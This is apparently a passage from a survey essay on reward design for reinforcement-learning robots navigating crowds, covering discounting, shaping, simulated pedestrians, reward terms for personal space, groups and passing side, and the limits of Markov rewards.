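Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested potential-based shaping in a small grid world where the agent must find an opening in a line of lava. They set the potential to zero at the goal and in the lava, as the theorem requires. During the first 500,000 training steps, agents without shaping died in 22% of episodes, while agents with a potential based on straight-line distance died in 53% and learned no faster. A potential based on the shortest walkable path did speed up learning.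 In a crowd, the straight line may likewise lead into a group of people while the quickest route goes around them, but the comparison is limited because pedestrians, unlike lava, move.

The same experiments also show why designers penalize a robot for backing away. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a bonus that rewarded every approach without penalizing retreat. None of the 20 agents learned the task, and nearly all their final test runs went in loops, because an agent could collect the bonus again each time it backed away and returned. The ordinary progress reward prevents this by penalizing retreat.

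A progress term in the reward also cannot be the main cause of short-sightedness in general, because the SARL reward has none and Liu and colleagues still consider SARL short-sighted.

### Steep discounting and a short view

SARL discounts future rewards steeply, by a factor of 0.9 per second, but steep discounting does not always make a robot short-sighted. If the robot is rewarded only for arriving and the travel time of each route is known, the fastest route is best at any discount factor below 1.

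Discounting can affect which route the robot chooses when arrival times are uncertain. Suppose a gap in the crowd stays open half the time. If the robot tries the gap, it arrives after 8 seconds if the gap stays open and 14 if it closes, for an average of 11. A detour reliably takes 10.7 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, trying the gap is worth 0.330 and the detour 0.324, so the robot tries the gap even though it is slower on average. With a factor of 0.99 per quarter-second step, or about 0.96 per second, the detour is worth more. Steep discounting encourages a robot to enter gaps that may close, because arriving early raises the discounted reward more than arriving equally late lowers it.

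Discounting also gives the robot more incentive to push past people near the end of its trip. With 18 seconds to go, a two-second delay reduces the discounted arrival reward by about 0.03. With 2 seconds to go, the same delay reduces it by 0.15. The penalty for brushing past someone is the same in both places when it is incurred, so a robot that makes room for people at the start may not do so near its goal. These calculations show the incentive the reward creates, but experiments are needed to show how much it affects a trained robot's behavior.

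A robot may also act short-sightedly because it sees too little. Liu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both limit the robot's view to 5 metres, which is more realistic than the unlimited range in earlier simulations. If the robot and a pedestrian walk straight towards each other at 1 metre per second each, they will touch a little over two seconds after the pedestrian comes into view, or in less than two if the pedestrian walks faster. Pedestrians in the outdoor recordings began to react at 2.4 seconds, so 5 metres is just about enough for dodging one person in time. But it is too short for the robot to see that a stream of people is coming round the corner, or which side of the passage they are keeping to.

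Neither team varied the sensing range to measure its effect. But earlier robots that could detect everyone also acted short-sightedly, so a limited range can at most worsen the problem.

### The people it practised on

Much better evidence points to the simulated pedestrians. In *A Comparative Study of Human Motion Models in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2025) varied the pedestrians while keeping the SARL reward, including its time-step factor, fixed. They trained robots among pedestrians that followed either ORCA, the social force model of Helbing and Molnár, or a version of the social force model that includes the way a person is facing, so that simulated people seldom move sideways. They combined each pedestrian model with three learning methods and three sets of training scenarios, then tested the resulting 27 policies among 5 to 25 people.

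The robots behaved quite differently depending on which pedestrians they had trained among. The team took SARL robots that had trained on a mixture of scenarios and tested each in 3,000 runs. Those trained among social-force pedestrians stayed more than half a metre from people for more of the time, moved most smoothly, and tended to slow down where paths crossed. Those trained among pedestrians with a facing direction took the shortest and quickest routes but came closer to people. Those trained among ORCA pedestrians were the least considerate, changing speed and direction more abruptly, especially in dense crowds. The kind of pedestrian the robots met in the tests mattered much less.

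The training scenario had a similar effect. Robots trained only against an oncoming stream of people learned to keep well away from them, and some ran out of time before reaching the goal. Robots trained only in a scenario where everyone crossed through the middle of a circle were quicker and passed closer to people.

All these robots trained on the same reward function, so the reward alone cannot explain why some braked for people and others jerked past them. Similarly, crowd following emerged in a system called HiCrowd without a reward for it. The reward may still be partly to blame, since it may well be too weak to rule out the ruder policies. But a designer who sees a robot swerve late should check the simulator before rewriting the reward, especially if the simulated pedestrians follow ORCA.

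The way those pedestrians respond to the robot also matters. If they always give way, the robot can learn to push through and rely on them to avoid it. Liu and colleagues therefore made the robot invisible to them, and Van Der Meer and colleagues did the same during training. But then the robot learns that nobody will ever make room for it, the same assumption that made the planners in the cafeteria freeze. Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that real people do react. These two settings, in which pedestrians either always give way or never do, correspond closely to the options that Trautman rejected, except that here the assumption about people is built into the training data instead of a forecast.

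### Training that stops short

A robot may also behave badly because its training didn't find a policy that scores well on its reward. In tests by Van Der Meer and colleagues, robots trained among pedestrians with a facing direction earned more reward than those trained among the other two kinds, and training on a mixture of scenarios led to more reward than training on either alone. The lower-scoring robots had the same reward function and network, so better policies existed that their training had not found. Rewards levelled off after about 6,000 of the 10,000 training episodes, which shows that training had stopped helping, but the robots could still have been well short of the best policy.

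In one grid experiment, on a map with one wall and a single opening, Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave ten agents with a narrow view a shaping term that should be harmless according to the theorem. Three of them never learned the task and went in loops until time ran out, while all ten agents without the term learned it. A correct shaping term gives an agent a small bonus for standing still far from the goal. The team suspected this bonus was the cause, so they shifted the potential to turn it into a penalty, but two of the next ten agents still failed. The cause is still unknown, but the best policy was essentially the same in every case, so the failures came from the learning process.

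This makes it hard to tell from a robot's behaviour in a crowd whether its reward is at fault. If the robot pushes into a gap that closes, the reward may favour pushing in, as in the calculation with the steep discount, or it may favour waiting, which the robot never learned to do. Comparing the rewards for pushing in and for waiting, as Knox and colleagues do for driving manoeuvres, would distinguish the two cases.

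### Teaching the robot to look ahead

The most direct remedy is to give the robot predictions of where people will be and penalise it for being in the way. Liu and colleagues add a predictor that estimates each visible pedestrian's next five positions. The robot loses 10 points of reward if it overlaps a position predicted for one step later, and the penalty halves for each further step ahead. Only the largest penalty counts. Since a metre of progress adds only 2 points, cutting in front of someone rarely increases the robot's total reward.

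Four versions were compared in 500 test runs each. The simulated people walked at different speeds and sometimes changed destination.

| What the robot knew about the next five steps | Reached the goal | Time spent where someone was about to be |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 16.1% |
| Predictions that everyone walks straight on | 87% | 7.0% |
| Predictions from a trained neural network | 89% | 4.2% |
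| The true future positions | 90% | 1.7% |

The improvement is large, and most of it came from the crudest forecast. This forecast worked well partly because ORCA pedestrians walk straight when nobody is near them, as Liu and colleagues point out. Even the robot that knew the pedestrians' true future positions failed in one run out of ten, so knowing the next few steps perfectly was not enough in a crowd that never made room.

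All four versions also had the same progress reward, without the γ. That reward may contribute to myopia, but it did not stop a robot from learning to keep out of people's way. However, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the new penalty, because the robot without predictions lacked both the penalty and the forecast positions in its observations. Separating the two effects would have required a version with the forecasts but no penalty. The team also tried the method on a real robot, which succeeded in 15 of 18 trials among one to four slowly walking people. In the failures, it turned too widely and hit a wall.

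A robot can also plan too far ahead. Shi and colleagues use a planner that computes a path over a set number of future steps, makes the first move and then plans again. With few steps the robot reacts late, and with many it becomes overcautious because distant forecasts are unreliable, so they use reinforcement learning to choose the number of steps at each moment. A second network estimates from people's movements who is likely to cooperate, and the planner lets the robot move closer to those people.

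They tested this among 20 pedestrians, with none, five or ten of them reacting to the robot. When ten reacted, the robot reached its goal in 96.4% of 250 runs, compared with 89.6% for the method of Liu and colleagues. It took 9.9 seconds on average instead of 12.4, and it ran out of time in 0.8% of runs instead of 4.8%, so it froze less. But it spent 20.4% of its time closer to people than the safety distance, compared with 11.5% for the older method. When no pedestrians reacted, the new robot still arrived more often, but it spent twice as much time too close to people and had slightly more collisions (11.6% compared with 10%).

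Shi and colleagues conclude that their robot succeeds more often and arrives sooner while maintaining social compliance. But by their own measure of comfort, it arrived sooner by crowding people. They report success rates for planning with a fixed number of steps but not for the system without its estimates of cooperation, so some of the benefit could come from squeezing past people who were expected to give way rather than from planning the right distance ahead.

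## Can engineers add the missing norms as reward terms?

The SARL reward has no terms for companions, lanes or passing sides. Designers could add them, but few have. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, observe that much of the research leaves social norms to emerge during training instead of teaching them. Still, handwritten terms now exist for most of the norms that roboticists care about, and each works better on its own than critics of handcrafted rewards suggest, though combining them is harder.

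### Which side to pass on

It is much easier to describe what pedestrians avoid doing than exactly how they pass one another, because even the same person takes a different path each time. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) built SA-CADRL on this difference in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When two walkers meet head-on, they can both move to the right or both to the left, and neither choice is quicker. A small penalty on one choice is enough to favour the other, so the engineer only has to define the unwanted behaviour roughly.

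A robot that should keep right loses a fixed amount of reward at each step in which the nearest person fits one of these descriptions:

- walking towards the robot, 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to its right
- walking more slowly in roughly the same direction, up to 3 metres ahead and up to 1 metre to its left
- crossing the robot's path from one particular side, less than 2 metres away

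The robot can avoid the first penalty by moving right, which puts the oncoming person on its left. It learns from the second penalty to overtake on the left.

The size of these regions mainly affected training. With the regions above, the robots learned the rule within 700 training runs, but with regions 30% smaller they needed 1,250. Larger regions could make training unstable. When training succeeded, the size made little difference to the result, because a robot that follows the rule rarely enters the regions.

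The penalty alone did not always teach robots to pass on the right. A robot that has learned to pass on the left seldom discovers the alternative by trying random moves, so the team mirrored some of the training paths, turning left-hand passes into right-hand ones. Without the mirrored paths, some robots still passed on the wrong side after 2,000 runs because they had not found the behaviour the reward favoured.

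In random encounters between two simulated agents, those trained to keep right did so in 98% of passes, 85% of crossings and 83% of overtakings, which the paper summarizes as roughly an 85–15 preference. The agents still break the norm when following it would take too long.

Chen and colleagues also trained SA-CADRL without the penalty, and the agents still developed a convention, though not a human one. They passed on the right 90% of the time and overtook on the right 63% of the time, which mixes the rules of right-hand and left-hand countries. Agents trained with the older method CADRL passed on the right when they were alike, but on the left when they differed in size and speed. The best argument for writing the norm down is that a reward for efficiency gives agents a reason to settle on some convention, but which one they settled on in these tests depended on accidents of training.

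The penalty also added little delay. According to the paper, it raised the average by about 20%, which in the two-agent tests meant an increase from 0.25 seconds with CADRL to about 0.3 seconds.

With four agents, the robots trained to keep right did so in 88% of passes but only about 70% of crossings and overtakings. The penalty counts only the nearest person, so a robot can be on the wrong side of everyone else without being penalised. The researchers also measured compliance using the same regions as in the reward, so the percentages show how often the robots avoided those regions, not whether pedestrians found them polite. The right-hand version completed ten runs at walking pace on a real vehicle in a busy university building. About ten people a minute came within 2 metres, and the safety driver never had to step in.

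A more recent paper, *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026), treats the favoured side as a local setting. Its method first trains a robot with the SARL reward, then adapts it to a place by adding a penalty of 0.25 for failing to keep left, failing to keep right or leaving a marked strip. During this second stage the original policy stays frozen and the robot only learns which of the policy's possible actions to choose, so it has less opportunity to try something dangerous. In a simulated corridor with five pedestrians, the robot learned to keep right or stay in the strip with almost no loss of success.

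It is less clear that a robot should always pass on the same side, because such a rule slowed the volunteers in the arena. A passing rule probably suits two people meeting in a corridor better than a crowd.

### Personal space

Personal distance is the easiest norm to write as a reward term, and most reward functions already include a crude version of it. It is harder to choose how the penalty should vary. SARL's penalty depends only on distance, but the recordings of pedestrians suggest that people respond to how soon they would collide.

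Maddumage, Kodagoda and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Velocity-Based Reward Model for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty that depends on relative velocity instead. Before they cap it and apply an offset, the penalty for each pedestrian is proportional to

exp(−c · [(v + 1)^(−1.8) · x² + (v + 1)^0.2 · y²])

when the robot is on the side towards which the person is moving, relative to the robot. Here v is their relative speed, x is the distance along the line of that relative motion, and y is the distance to the side of it. If neither moves relative to the other, the penalty region is a circle. If they approach each other at 3 metres per second, the region reaches about three and a half times as far ahead and gets slightly narrower. The robot therefore loses reward for rushing at somebody from a distance, but not for walking quietly beside them at the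 same distance.

With 20 simulated pedestrians, this change raised SARL's success rate from 44% to 59% and its average shortest time to collision from 3.3 to 3.8 seconds. But it lowered the success rate of another method, SOADRL, from 34% to 25%. Maddumage and colleagues suspected that SOADRL did worse because part of its network handles fixed obstacles, and the training included none. Further training with obstacles helped in moderate crowds, but not in the densest one.

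Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, went back to Hall's four zones. They surround each person with a field of discomfort that depends on the distance d:

φ(d) = Σ A · exp(−(d − μ)² / 2σ²)

The sum has one bell curve for each zone. The curves peak at 0, 0.45, 1 and 2.6 metres, and their heights A fall from 0.5 for the intimate zone to 0.05 for the public one. The fields of neighbouring people add up, and a further formula keeps the total below 1. The robot's cost C is the average of this total over everything within 5 metres, with nearby points counting for more. At each step the robot receives

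−λ · (C now − C one step earlier)

with λ = 15, so it loses reward for moving into people's space and gains reward for moving out.

The researchers compared this with three alternatives: no social term, Maddumage's penalty, and a distance penalty from *L2B* (Nishimura and Yonetani, 2020), in which the robot can also beep at people to clear a path. They trained two learning methods, AttnGraph (Liu and colleagues' method) and MultiSoc. The table gives the averages for a simulated corridor with 15 people. The distances come from successful runs only.

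| Social term | AttnGraph: success | AttnGraph: closest approach | MultiSoc: success | MultiSoc: closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0.16 m | 60% | 0.19 m |
| Distance penalty | 67% | 0.34 m | 66% | 0.35 m |
| Relative velocity | 59% | 0.35 m | 77% | 0.61 m |
| Hall's zones | 74% | 0.67 m | 80% | 0.71 m |

The new term did best on both measures. It lengthened AttnGraph's trips from 13.4 to 14.4 seconds, which seems acceptable for four times the distance. The table also shows how unpredictable a reward term's effect can be. In the same corridor with the same pedestrians, the relative-velocity penalty lowered one method's success rate by 13 percentage points and raised the other's by 17.

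### How much of the penalty is left?

A weight of 15 looks large in a reward function that gives 10 for arriving and 1 for each metre of progress. But the zone term consists of differences, so it splits in the same way as the progress reward. If C is the cost before a step and C′ the cost after it, then

−λ(C′ − C) = (λC − γλC′) − (1 − γ)λC′

The first part is harmless shaping, except at the end of a run. The second penalizes the robot at every step it spends near people, but with γ = 0.99 its weight is 0.15, one hundredth of the nominal weight. A robot that passes close to somebody therefore loses reward as it approaches and regains nearly all of it as it moves away.

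The cancellation is incomplete at the end of a run. The robot's last step brings only the reward for arriving or the penalty for a collision, so a robot that finishes among people never gets back what it lost by approaching them. Even so, the effect on behaviour is surprisingly large for such a small standing penalty. The term may mainly change what the robots discover during training, as shaping did in the grid-world experiments, where it sometimes led agents into trouble. Here it may have led the robots towards open space. Training a robot on the small standing penalty alone would test this explanation.

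The averaging also blurs the zones, because a point's weight falls slowly with distance from the robot. A point 3.3 metres away still counts 61% as much as one at the robot's centre. A calculation from the published settings gives a reward loss of about 0.6 when the robot moves from 5 metres to 1 metre from a lone person, but only about 0.02 when it moves from 1 metre to half a metre. The term therefore hardly distinguishes a polite distance from an intimate one. It mostly measures how crowded the surroundings are, which fits the wide detours that the trained robots took around the crowd.

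Soualhi and colleagues also varied the penalty's weight. Heavier weights kept the robot further from people, but very heavy ones reduced its success rate because it avoided gaps it could have used. Such a penalty discourages intrusions but doesn't prevent them, so they propose strict limits as a next step.

### Should it matter which way people face?

Walking past someone's face is more intrusive than walking behind their back, so Soualhi and colleagues tried stretching the penalty field in each pedestrian's direction of motion. With the stretched field, AttnGraph robots spent 11.7% of their time within 0.45 metres of people, compared with 6.6% with the round field, and they intruded about equally often in front of people and behind them. The researchers think the penalty changed too abruptly whenever somebody turned, which made it hard to learn from.

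Kou, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *RLSLM*, got the opposite result with people who stood still. Their discomfort field comes from behavioural experiments in psychology, and its strength falls with the square of the distance. With the fitted values, it is nearly one and a half times as strong in front of a person as behind. When they removed the part that depends on heading, the number of test scenes in which the agent passed in front of people rose from 5 to 23, out of 42.

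The RLSLM study also included human ratings, which are rare in this literature. Thirty volunteers in virtual-reality headsets took the place of one of the standing figures while an agent walked past, and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. The RLSLM agent scored 4.21 on average, 1.12 points above the better of two rule-based methods. The comparison did not include a robot trained on an ordinary distance penalty, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the psychological detail. The weight mattered here too, since the agent took the shortest path when it was zero and became overcautious at four times the chosen value.

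The two results are compatible because a standing person's heading stays fixed, which gives the robot time to learn what the penalty depends on, while headings in a moving crowd keep changing.

A field that depends on heading also captures part of the norm about groups. The strong sides of two people's fields overlap in the gap between them when they face each other, whereas the weak sides overlap when they stand back to back. Pedestrians in the field experiments made a similar distinction between actors who looked at each other and actors who did not. But heading does not help with friends who walk side by side, since they face forwards and the gap is beside them. Round fields do not help either, because they overlap between strangers as well as between friends.

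### Going round a group

A reward can protect companions only if it depends on who is with whom. *Learning a Group-Aware Policy for Robot Navigation* (Katyal, Gao and colleagues, 2020) includes such a term. It uses the convex hull of each group, the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around the members. For two people, this is the line between them. The robot loses 0.25 at every step it is within 0.6 metres of the hull. It also loses 0.25 for a collision, and gains 1 for arriving and 0.1 for each metre of progress.

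This term solves the problem of the two companions strolling at half the robot's speed. A robot that overtakes them by passing between them spends about 2.4 seconds within 0.6 metres of the line joining them. With quarter-second steps, the penalty adds up to about 2.4, more than twice the reward for arriving. The robot loses far less reward by going around them, however far apart they are. Two strangers the same distance apart have no hull, so the robot may pass between them.

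The reward function needs data from the simulator on which pedestrians belong to the same group, but the trained robot does not, because it learns during training to recognise companions from the way they move. The simulated groups followed the model of Moussaïd and colleagues.

In 250 runs among ten pedestrians in about five groups, the robot cut through a group 20 times, while a SARL robot did so 258 times. The first robot reached its goal about as often (241 runs against 239) but took 10.2 seconds instead of 8.7. The pedestrians walked slightly faster and straighter when it was around, so part of its delay benefited other people.

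The difference is too large to dismiss, but the group penalty may not account for all of it. The new robot was also trained with a different algorithm and a progress reward, and Katyal and colleagues did not report results for a version without the group penalty.

Under these weights, a robot would also score higher by hitting a stranger than by splitting the strolling pair. Hitting the stranger incurs a penalty of 0.25 and forfeits the reward of 1 for arriving, plus a little reward for progress, so the robot loses roughly 1.3 to 1.7. Splitting the pair loses it 2.4. The designers surely did not intend this, and they may not have noticed, because the listed penalty is 0.25 for both a collision and an intrusion. The intrusion ends up with the larger total because it lasts for several steps, while a collision happens once.

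### Moving with the crowd

Walking with the flow needs a different kind of reward term, because the robot has to join pedestrians instead of avoiding them. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example. In this system, a learned policy decides where in the crowd the robot should head, and a planner gets it there without hitting anyone.

The reward first sorts the people within 5 metres into groups. A clustering algorithm puts people together if they are within 2 metres of each other, walk in directions less than 30 degrees apart and differ in speed by less than 1 metre per second. A group can consist of one person. Each group then gets a score for how well the robot's movement matches it:

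score = e^(−(Δv/0.5)²) · e^(−(Δθ/15°)²) · e^(−d²)

Δv is the difference between the robot's speed and the group's average speed, Δθ is the difference in heading, and d is the distance in metres to the nearest member. The robot receives the highest of these scores, plus a reward for progress and one for arriving. Because the factors are multiplied, one large mismatch brings the score close to zero. A robot that matches a group's speed and heading exactly scores 0.37 at 1 metre and 0.02 at 2 metres. At 1 metre, it scores 0.14 if its heading differs from the group's by 15 degrees.

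The policy outputs a "follow point" near the robot. The planner looks ten steps ahead, assuming that everyone keeps their current velocity, and steers the robot towards the point while avoiding people. After ten planner moves, the policy chooses a new point. Only the planner handles safety, and the reward has no penalty for collisions.

Zhu and colleagues tested HiCrowd in two ways, using scenes from real recordings with about seven pedestrians on average. In the first, simulated pedestrians started from the recorded positions and used ORCA to avoid the robot. In the second, they followed the recorded paths and ignored the robot.

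| Method | Success, people react | Average time, people react | Success, replayed | Collisions, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 100% | 19.1 s | 88% | 12% |
| The planner alone | 98% | 28.3 s | 76% | 9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 100% | 26.5 s | 55% | 44% |
| ORCA | 77% | 43.4 s | 61% | 26% |
| SARL | 78% | 33.3 s | 24% | 71% |

The fairest comparison is with the planner alone, because the methods of Liu and colleagues and of ORCA output movements in any direction, which Zhu and colleagues had to convert for a robot that turns like a car. The planner steers straight for the goal, and following the crowd made HiCrowd nine seconds faster when people reacted to the robot. When they did not, HiCrowd never ran out of time, while the planner did in 15% of runs. But HiCrowd had slightly more collisions, perhaps because it spent more of its time close to people. In denser simulated streams,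 HiCrowd succeeded in 99% of the replayed runs and the planner in 91%.

A robot that can't see far can make up for it by following people who are already getting through, as one simulated scene shows. The robot's goal lay straight ahead and the way looked clear, but a stream of pedestrians was approaching from beyond its 5-metre view. The planner and ORCA drove into the stream and got stuck. SARL made a long detour, and Liu and colleagues' robot forced groups to split up around it. HiCrowd joined people walking its way, took a longer path and arrived first.

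The team then ran 20 trials in a science museum on a holiday, where the robot often had to get past about ten people. It joined streams of people, crossed them and moved against them without colliding or freezing. It also drove at Expo 2025 in Osaka. For safety, the museum robot only moved while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors may have made way for the supervisor rather than the robot. The team did not test any other method in the museum for comparison or report visitors' opinions.

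### Did the robot need a reward for following?

Zhu and colleagues also trained HiCrowd with three weights on the reward term for following crowds. It learned quickly with a weight of 1 or 5. With a weight of zero it learned more slowly but still converged, and they report that it came to follow crowds anyway, because this is the best way through a dense crowd.

This result counts against the claim that handcrafted rewards cannot teach a robot to move with a crowd, because the reward in that version had only two terms, one for progress and one for arriving. However, the planner made the task easier, since the policy only had to choose where to head and could not learn to bump into people. A policy that also controlled the wheels might not have learned to follow the crowd so readily. The evidence that this behavior emerged is also fairly thin, because the paper does not report how often each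 version moved with a stream of pedestrians.

The trained robots may also have earned little from the reward term for following people. When the recorded pedestrians reacted to the robot, its average minimum distance to people was 1.5 metres, where the term's distance factor is only 0.1. The factor is highest at zero distance, so the term rewards tailgating, which the planner counteracts.

A robot can also learn to follow a crowd without any such reward. *Following Social Groups* (Yao, Zhang and Oh, 2019) uses a network trained on recorded pedestrians to pick a group going the robot's way, which the robot then joins. In an online study, 466 participants viewed the results of a small trial with six walkers in two groups. When the robot drove straight for its goal, 95% said it had forced people to change their paths, compared with 4% when it followed a group. People seem to notice the difference,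 although these participants were judging one staged encounter as onlookers.

A following term therefore benefits the robot mainly by speeding up learning. It would matter more where following slows the robot but saves other people time, as in a slow lane. HiCrowd's tests did not include such a case, and its score would not resolve it, because the robot receives the score for whichever group it matches best.

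### When the terms meet

Suppose a designer now adds all these terms to one reward. Some of them conflict.

Lanes can form on either side of a passage. If the people going the robot's way are on the left, the oncoming stream is on the robot's right, in the region where SA-CADRL's rule applies. The robot then loses reward for keeping to its lane, but only when the nearest person is oncoming, not when it is the person the robot is following.

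The terms for flow and for groups conflict more directly. HiCrowd's clustering would treat three friends walking together as a group to follow, and the flow score is highest among them, where the convex-hull penalty also applies. With a strong enough hull penalty, the robot scores best just outside the penalised area, about 0.6 metres from the nearest friend. People don't want a robot that close behind them, so the designer also needs a personal-space term and has to weigh it against the other two.

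Designers have also written reward terms for giving way. Vaglio and colleagues include one that teaches the robot to stop and wait when a person is close. This is polite at a doorway, but in a moving crowd somebody is always close, and a robot that stops there holds up everyone behind it. A reward by Flögel and colleagues, restated in *SINRL* (2025), instead penalises the robot for differing in velocity from each person nearby. If one of those people is walking and another is standing still, no speed avoids both penalties.

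Even a single weight may have no value that suits every crowd. In L2B, the robot loses reward for coming too close to people and for beeping at them, and the simulated pedestrians move aside when it beeps. Nishimura and Yonetani trained it with four penalties for beeping. Lower penalties led to more successful runs among 15 pedestrians, because the robot could clear a short path, but to fewer among 20, because people had no room to move aside.

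Katyal and colleagues acknowledge that their own term has a similar limit, because a robot in a narrow corridor may be unable to respect a group at all. They suggest training a library of policies and choosing between them according to crowd density, layout and local culture, but an engineer would then have to write the rule for choosing.

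## Do norms resist being written as rewards in principle?

Engineers who keep adjusting conflicting reward terms are wasting their effort if no reward function could encode the norms. There are four reasons to suspect that none could. Norms can depend on what happened earlier, they differ from place to place, and they have more exceptions than anyone can list. A robot that maximises a weighted sum of reward terms will also break any norm if doing so earns it enough reward from the other terms.

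### Norms that depend on the past

Suppose a robot and a woman are both standing still at a narrow doorway. The robot should go if she stopped to let it through, but wait for her if it stopped first. Their positions and velocities are the same in both cases, so a reward function that depends only on the current state and the robot's action gives the same reward for going. This kind of reward function, called Markov, is standard in reinforcement learning.

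Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward. In their smallest example, there are two states and two actions, and the agent should use a different action in each state, in either arrangement. Any Markov reward that makes both arrangements optimal must make the two actions equally good in each state, so using the same action in both states is optimal too.

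The arithmetic is easy to follow in a corridor. Suppose a robot passes two people one after the other and returns to the middle in between. It may pass on either side, as long as it doesn't switch. Let a_L and a_R be the discounted rewards for passing the first person on the left and on the right, and b_L and b_R the same for the second person. To favour consistency, both of the sums

a_L + b_L and a_R + b_R

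have to be larger than both of the sums

a_L + b_R and a_R + b_L

But each pair of sums adds up to the same total, a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R, so no choice of numbers works.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could capture some of the sets. Random sets of policies are not much like norms, though, and the result relies on using a reward that can't depend on the past.

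If the state includes the side on which the robot passed the first person, the designer can reward it for passing the second on the same side, which solves the corridor problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise reports that a simple way of constructing a richer state resolves the counterexample.

A reward machine is a tidy way to add such a memory. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes it as a finite-state machine that specifies the reward. It has a few memory states, rules for moving between them when certain events happen, and rewards that depend on the states. For the doorway, the memory states could be "nobody has given way", "the person has given way" and "the robot has given way". The robot would lose reward for dawdling in the second state and for going first in the third.

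*Neural Reward Machines* (2024) explains that if the robot observes the memory state along with its surroundings, the reward is Markov again and ordinary learning methods work. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express the kind of ordering in the two-state example. A similar memory would help a robot that follows people. The HiCrowd reward scores the robot against whichever group it matches best at each step, so it has no term for staying with the group it has been following.

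In a crowd of 20 people, the robot needs only one small memory per person, and a neural network can handle that many inputs. If each memory has three states, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, but the robot doesn't need to store each one separately.

The harder part is recognising the events. Someone has to write or train a detector for "gave way", and it must not count a man who stops to read a message. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, learned reward machines from data without a predefined list of events, but they tested the method in small artificial worlds. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that classical reward machines cannot represent noisy rewards, which would matter if the rewards came from people's varying reactions.

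### Left or right?

Two people who meet head-on in a corridor are playing what economists call a coordination game. Each can move to their own left or right. In this table, 1 means they pass smoothly and 0 means they block each other, with the robot's result listed first.

| | Person moves left | Person moves right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot moves left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Robot moves right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

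When two agents meet head-on, it is stable for both to move left or for both to move right, since neither gains by switching alone. A reward for arriving early is the same in both cases, which is why SA-CADRL needed a separate penalty to make its agents keep right.

Suppose that a fraction p of the local people move right. A robot that moves right passes smoothly with probability p, and one that moves left with probability 1 − p. The robot should move right if p is above one half, but the value of getting somewhere quickly doesn't determine p. The designer can put this local fact into the reward, as Nagahisa and colleagues do with separate keep-left and keep-right rules. Or the designer can give the simulated pedestrians the local habit, and then the robot may learn it from an ordinary reward for arriving.

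The side pedestrians favour differs between countries. Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, filmed 40 volunteers in a hospital corridor in Bordeaux. The volunteers slightly favoured the right when they walked round someone standing still, and favoured it much more when both were moving. Zanlungo, Ikeda and Kanda (2012), in *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model*, tracked pedestrians in an underground passage in Osaka for about six hours and found a strong tendency to walk on the left. People there also seemed to overtake on the right.

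Moussaïd and colleagues argue that the favoured side is a convention that reinforces itself. People who pick the same side as the majority have fewer awkward encounters, so a small majority grows. The side does not simply follow the rules for cars, because pedestrians in some parts of Great Britain keep right even though cars keep left. It doesn't seem to depend on people's bodies either. In *Go left or right?*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2019) had people cross a circle to the opposite point. Around 70% preferred the right, and handedness, gender and height made no significant difference.

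But not every preference for a side is a local convention. Waseda University's *Paper co-authored by Associate Professor FELICIANI Claudio has been published* (2026) describes a study published that year, which found that people walking around in open or confined spaces tend to turn left, so crowds drift counterclockwise. The researchers repeated the Spanish experiments in Japan to see whether culture was the cause. The Brighter Side's *Researchers find a surprising human bias toward counterclockwise motion* reports that the crowds turned the same way in both countries, even though people tend to dodge right in Spain and often dodge left in Japan. A designer who copied every left-right pattern from one country to another, or reversed them all, would get some wrong.

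The missing fact is usually easy to supply, since it may be a single setting for each city. That setting is less useful where the majority is small. If 70% of people in a corridor moved right, a robot that always moved right would still get in the way of the other 30%. An airport or an international sports event may have no settled convention, so the robot would do better to watch which way each person is starting to move.

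### The cases nobody thought of

None of the reward terms described so far covers a queue, a funeral procession or a tourist taking a photograph of a friend. A designer can add terms for these three, but there will always be other situations left uncovered.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare writing a reward function to writing a contract. Economists and lawyers know that a contract can't state what should happen in every possible case. Drafters fail to foresee some cases, leave out others to save effort, and omit matters that a court could not check. Contracts still work because law and custom fill many of the gaps.

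Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. One day there is a vase in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around this one because she knows that if she broke it, she could lose money or her reputation, or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that a robot needs some way to consult the norms around it. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) has since applied the same argument to language models.

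A reward function can use broad terms instead of listing cases, but those terms can miss some violations and be too strict in other situations. A penalty for every second by which the robot delays other people would apply to both the funeral and the queue, but it would barely penalize walking between the tourist and his friend, which spoils the picture. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a robot with a general penalty for disturbing things might go around the vase even when the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need.

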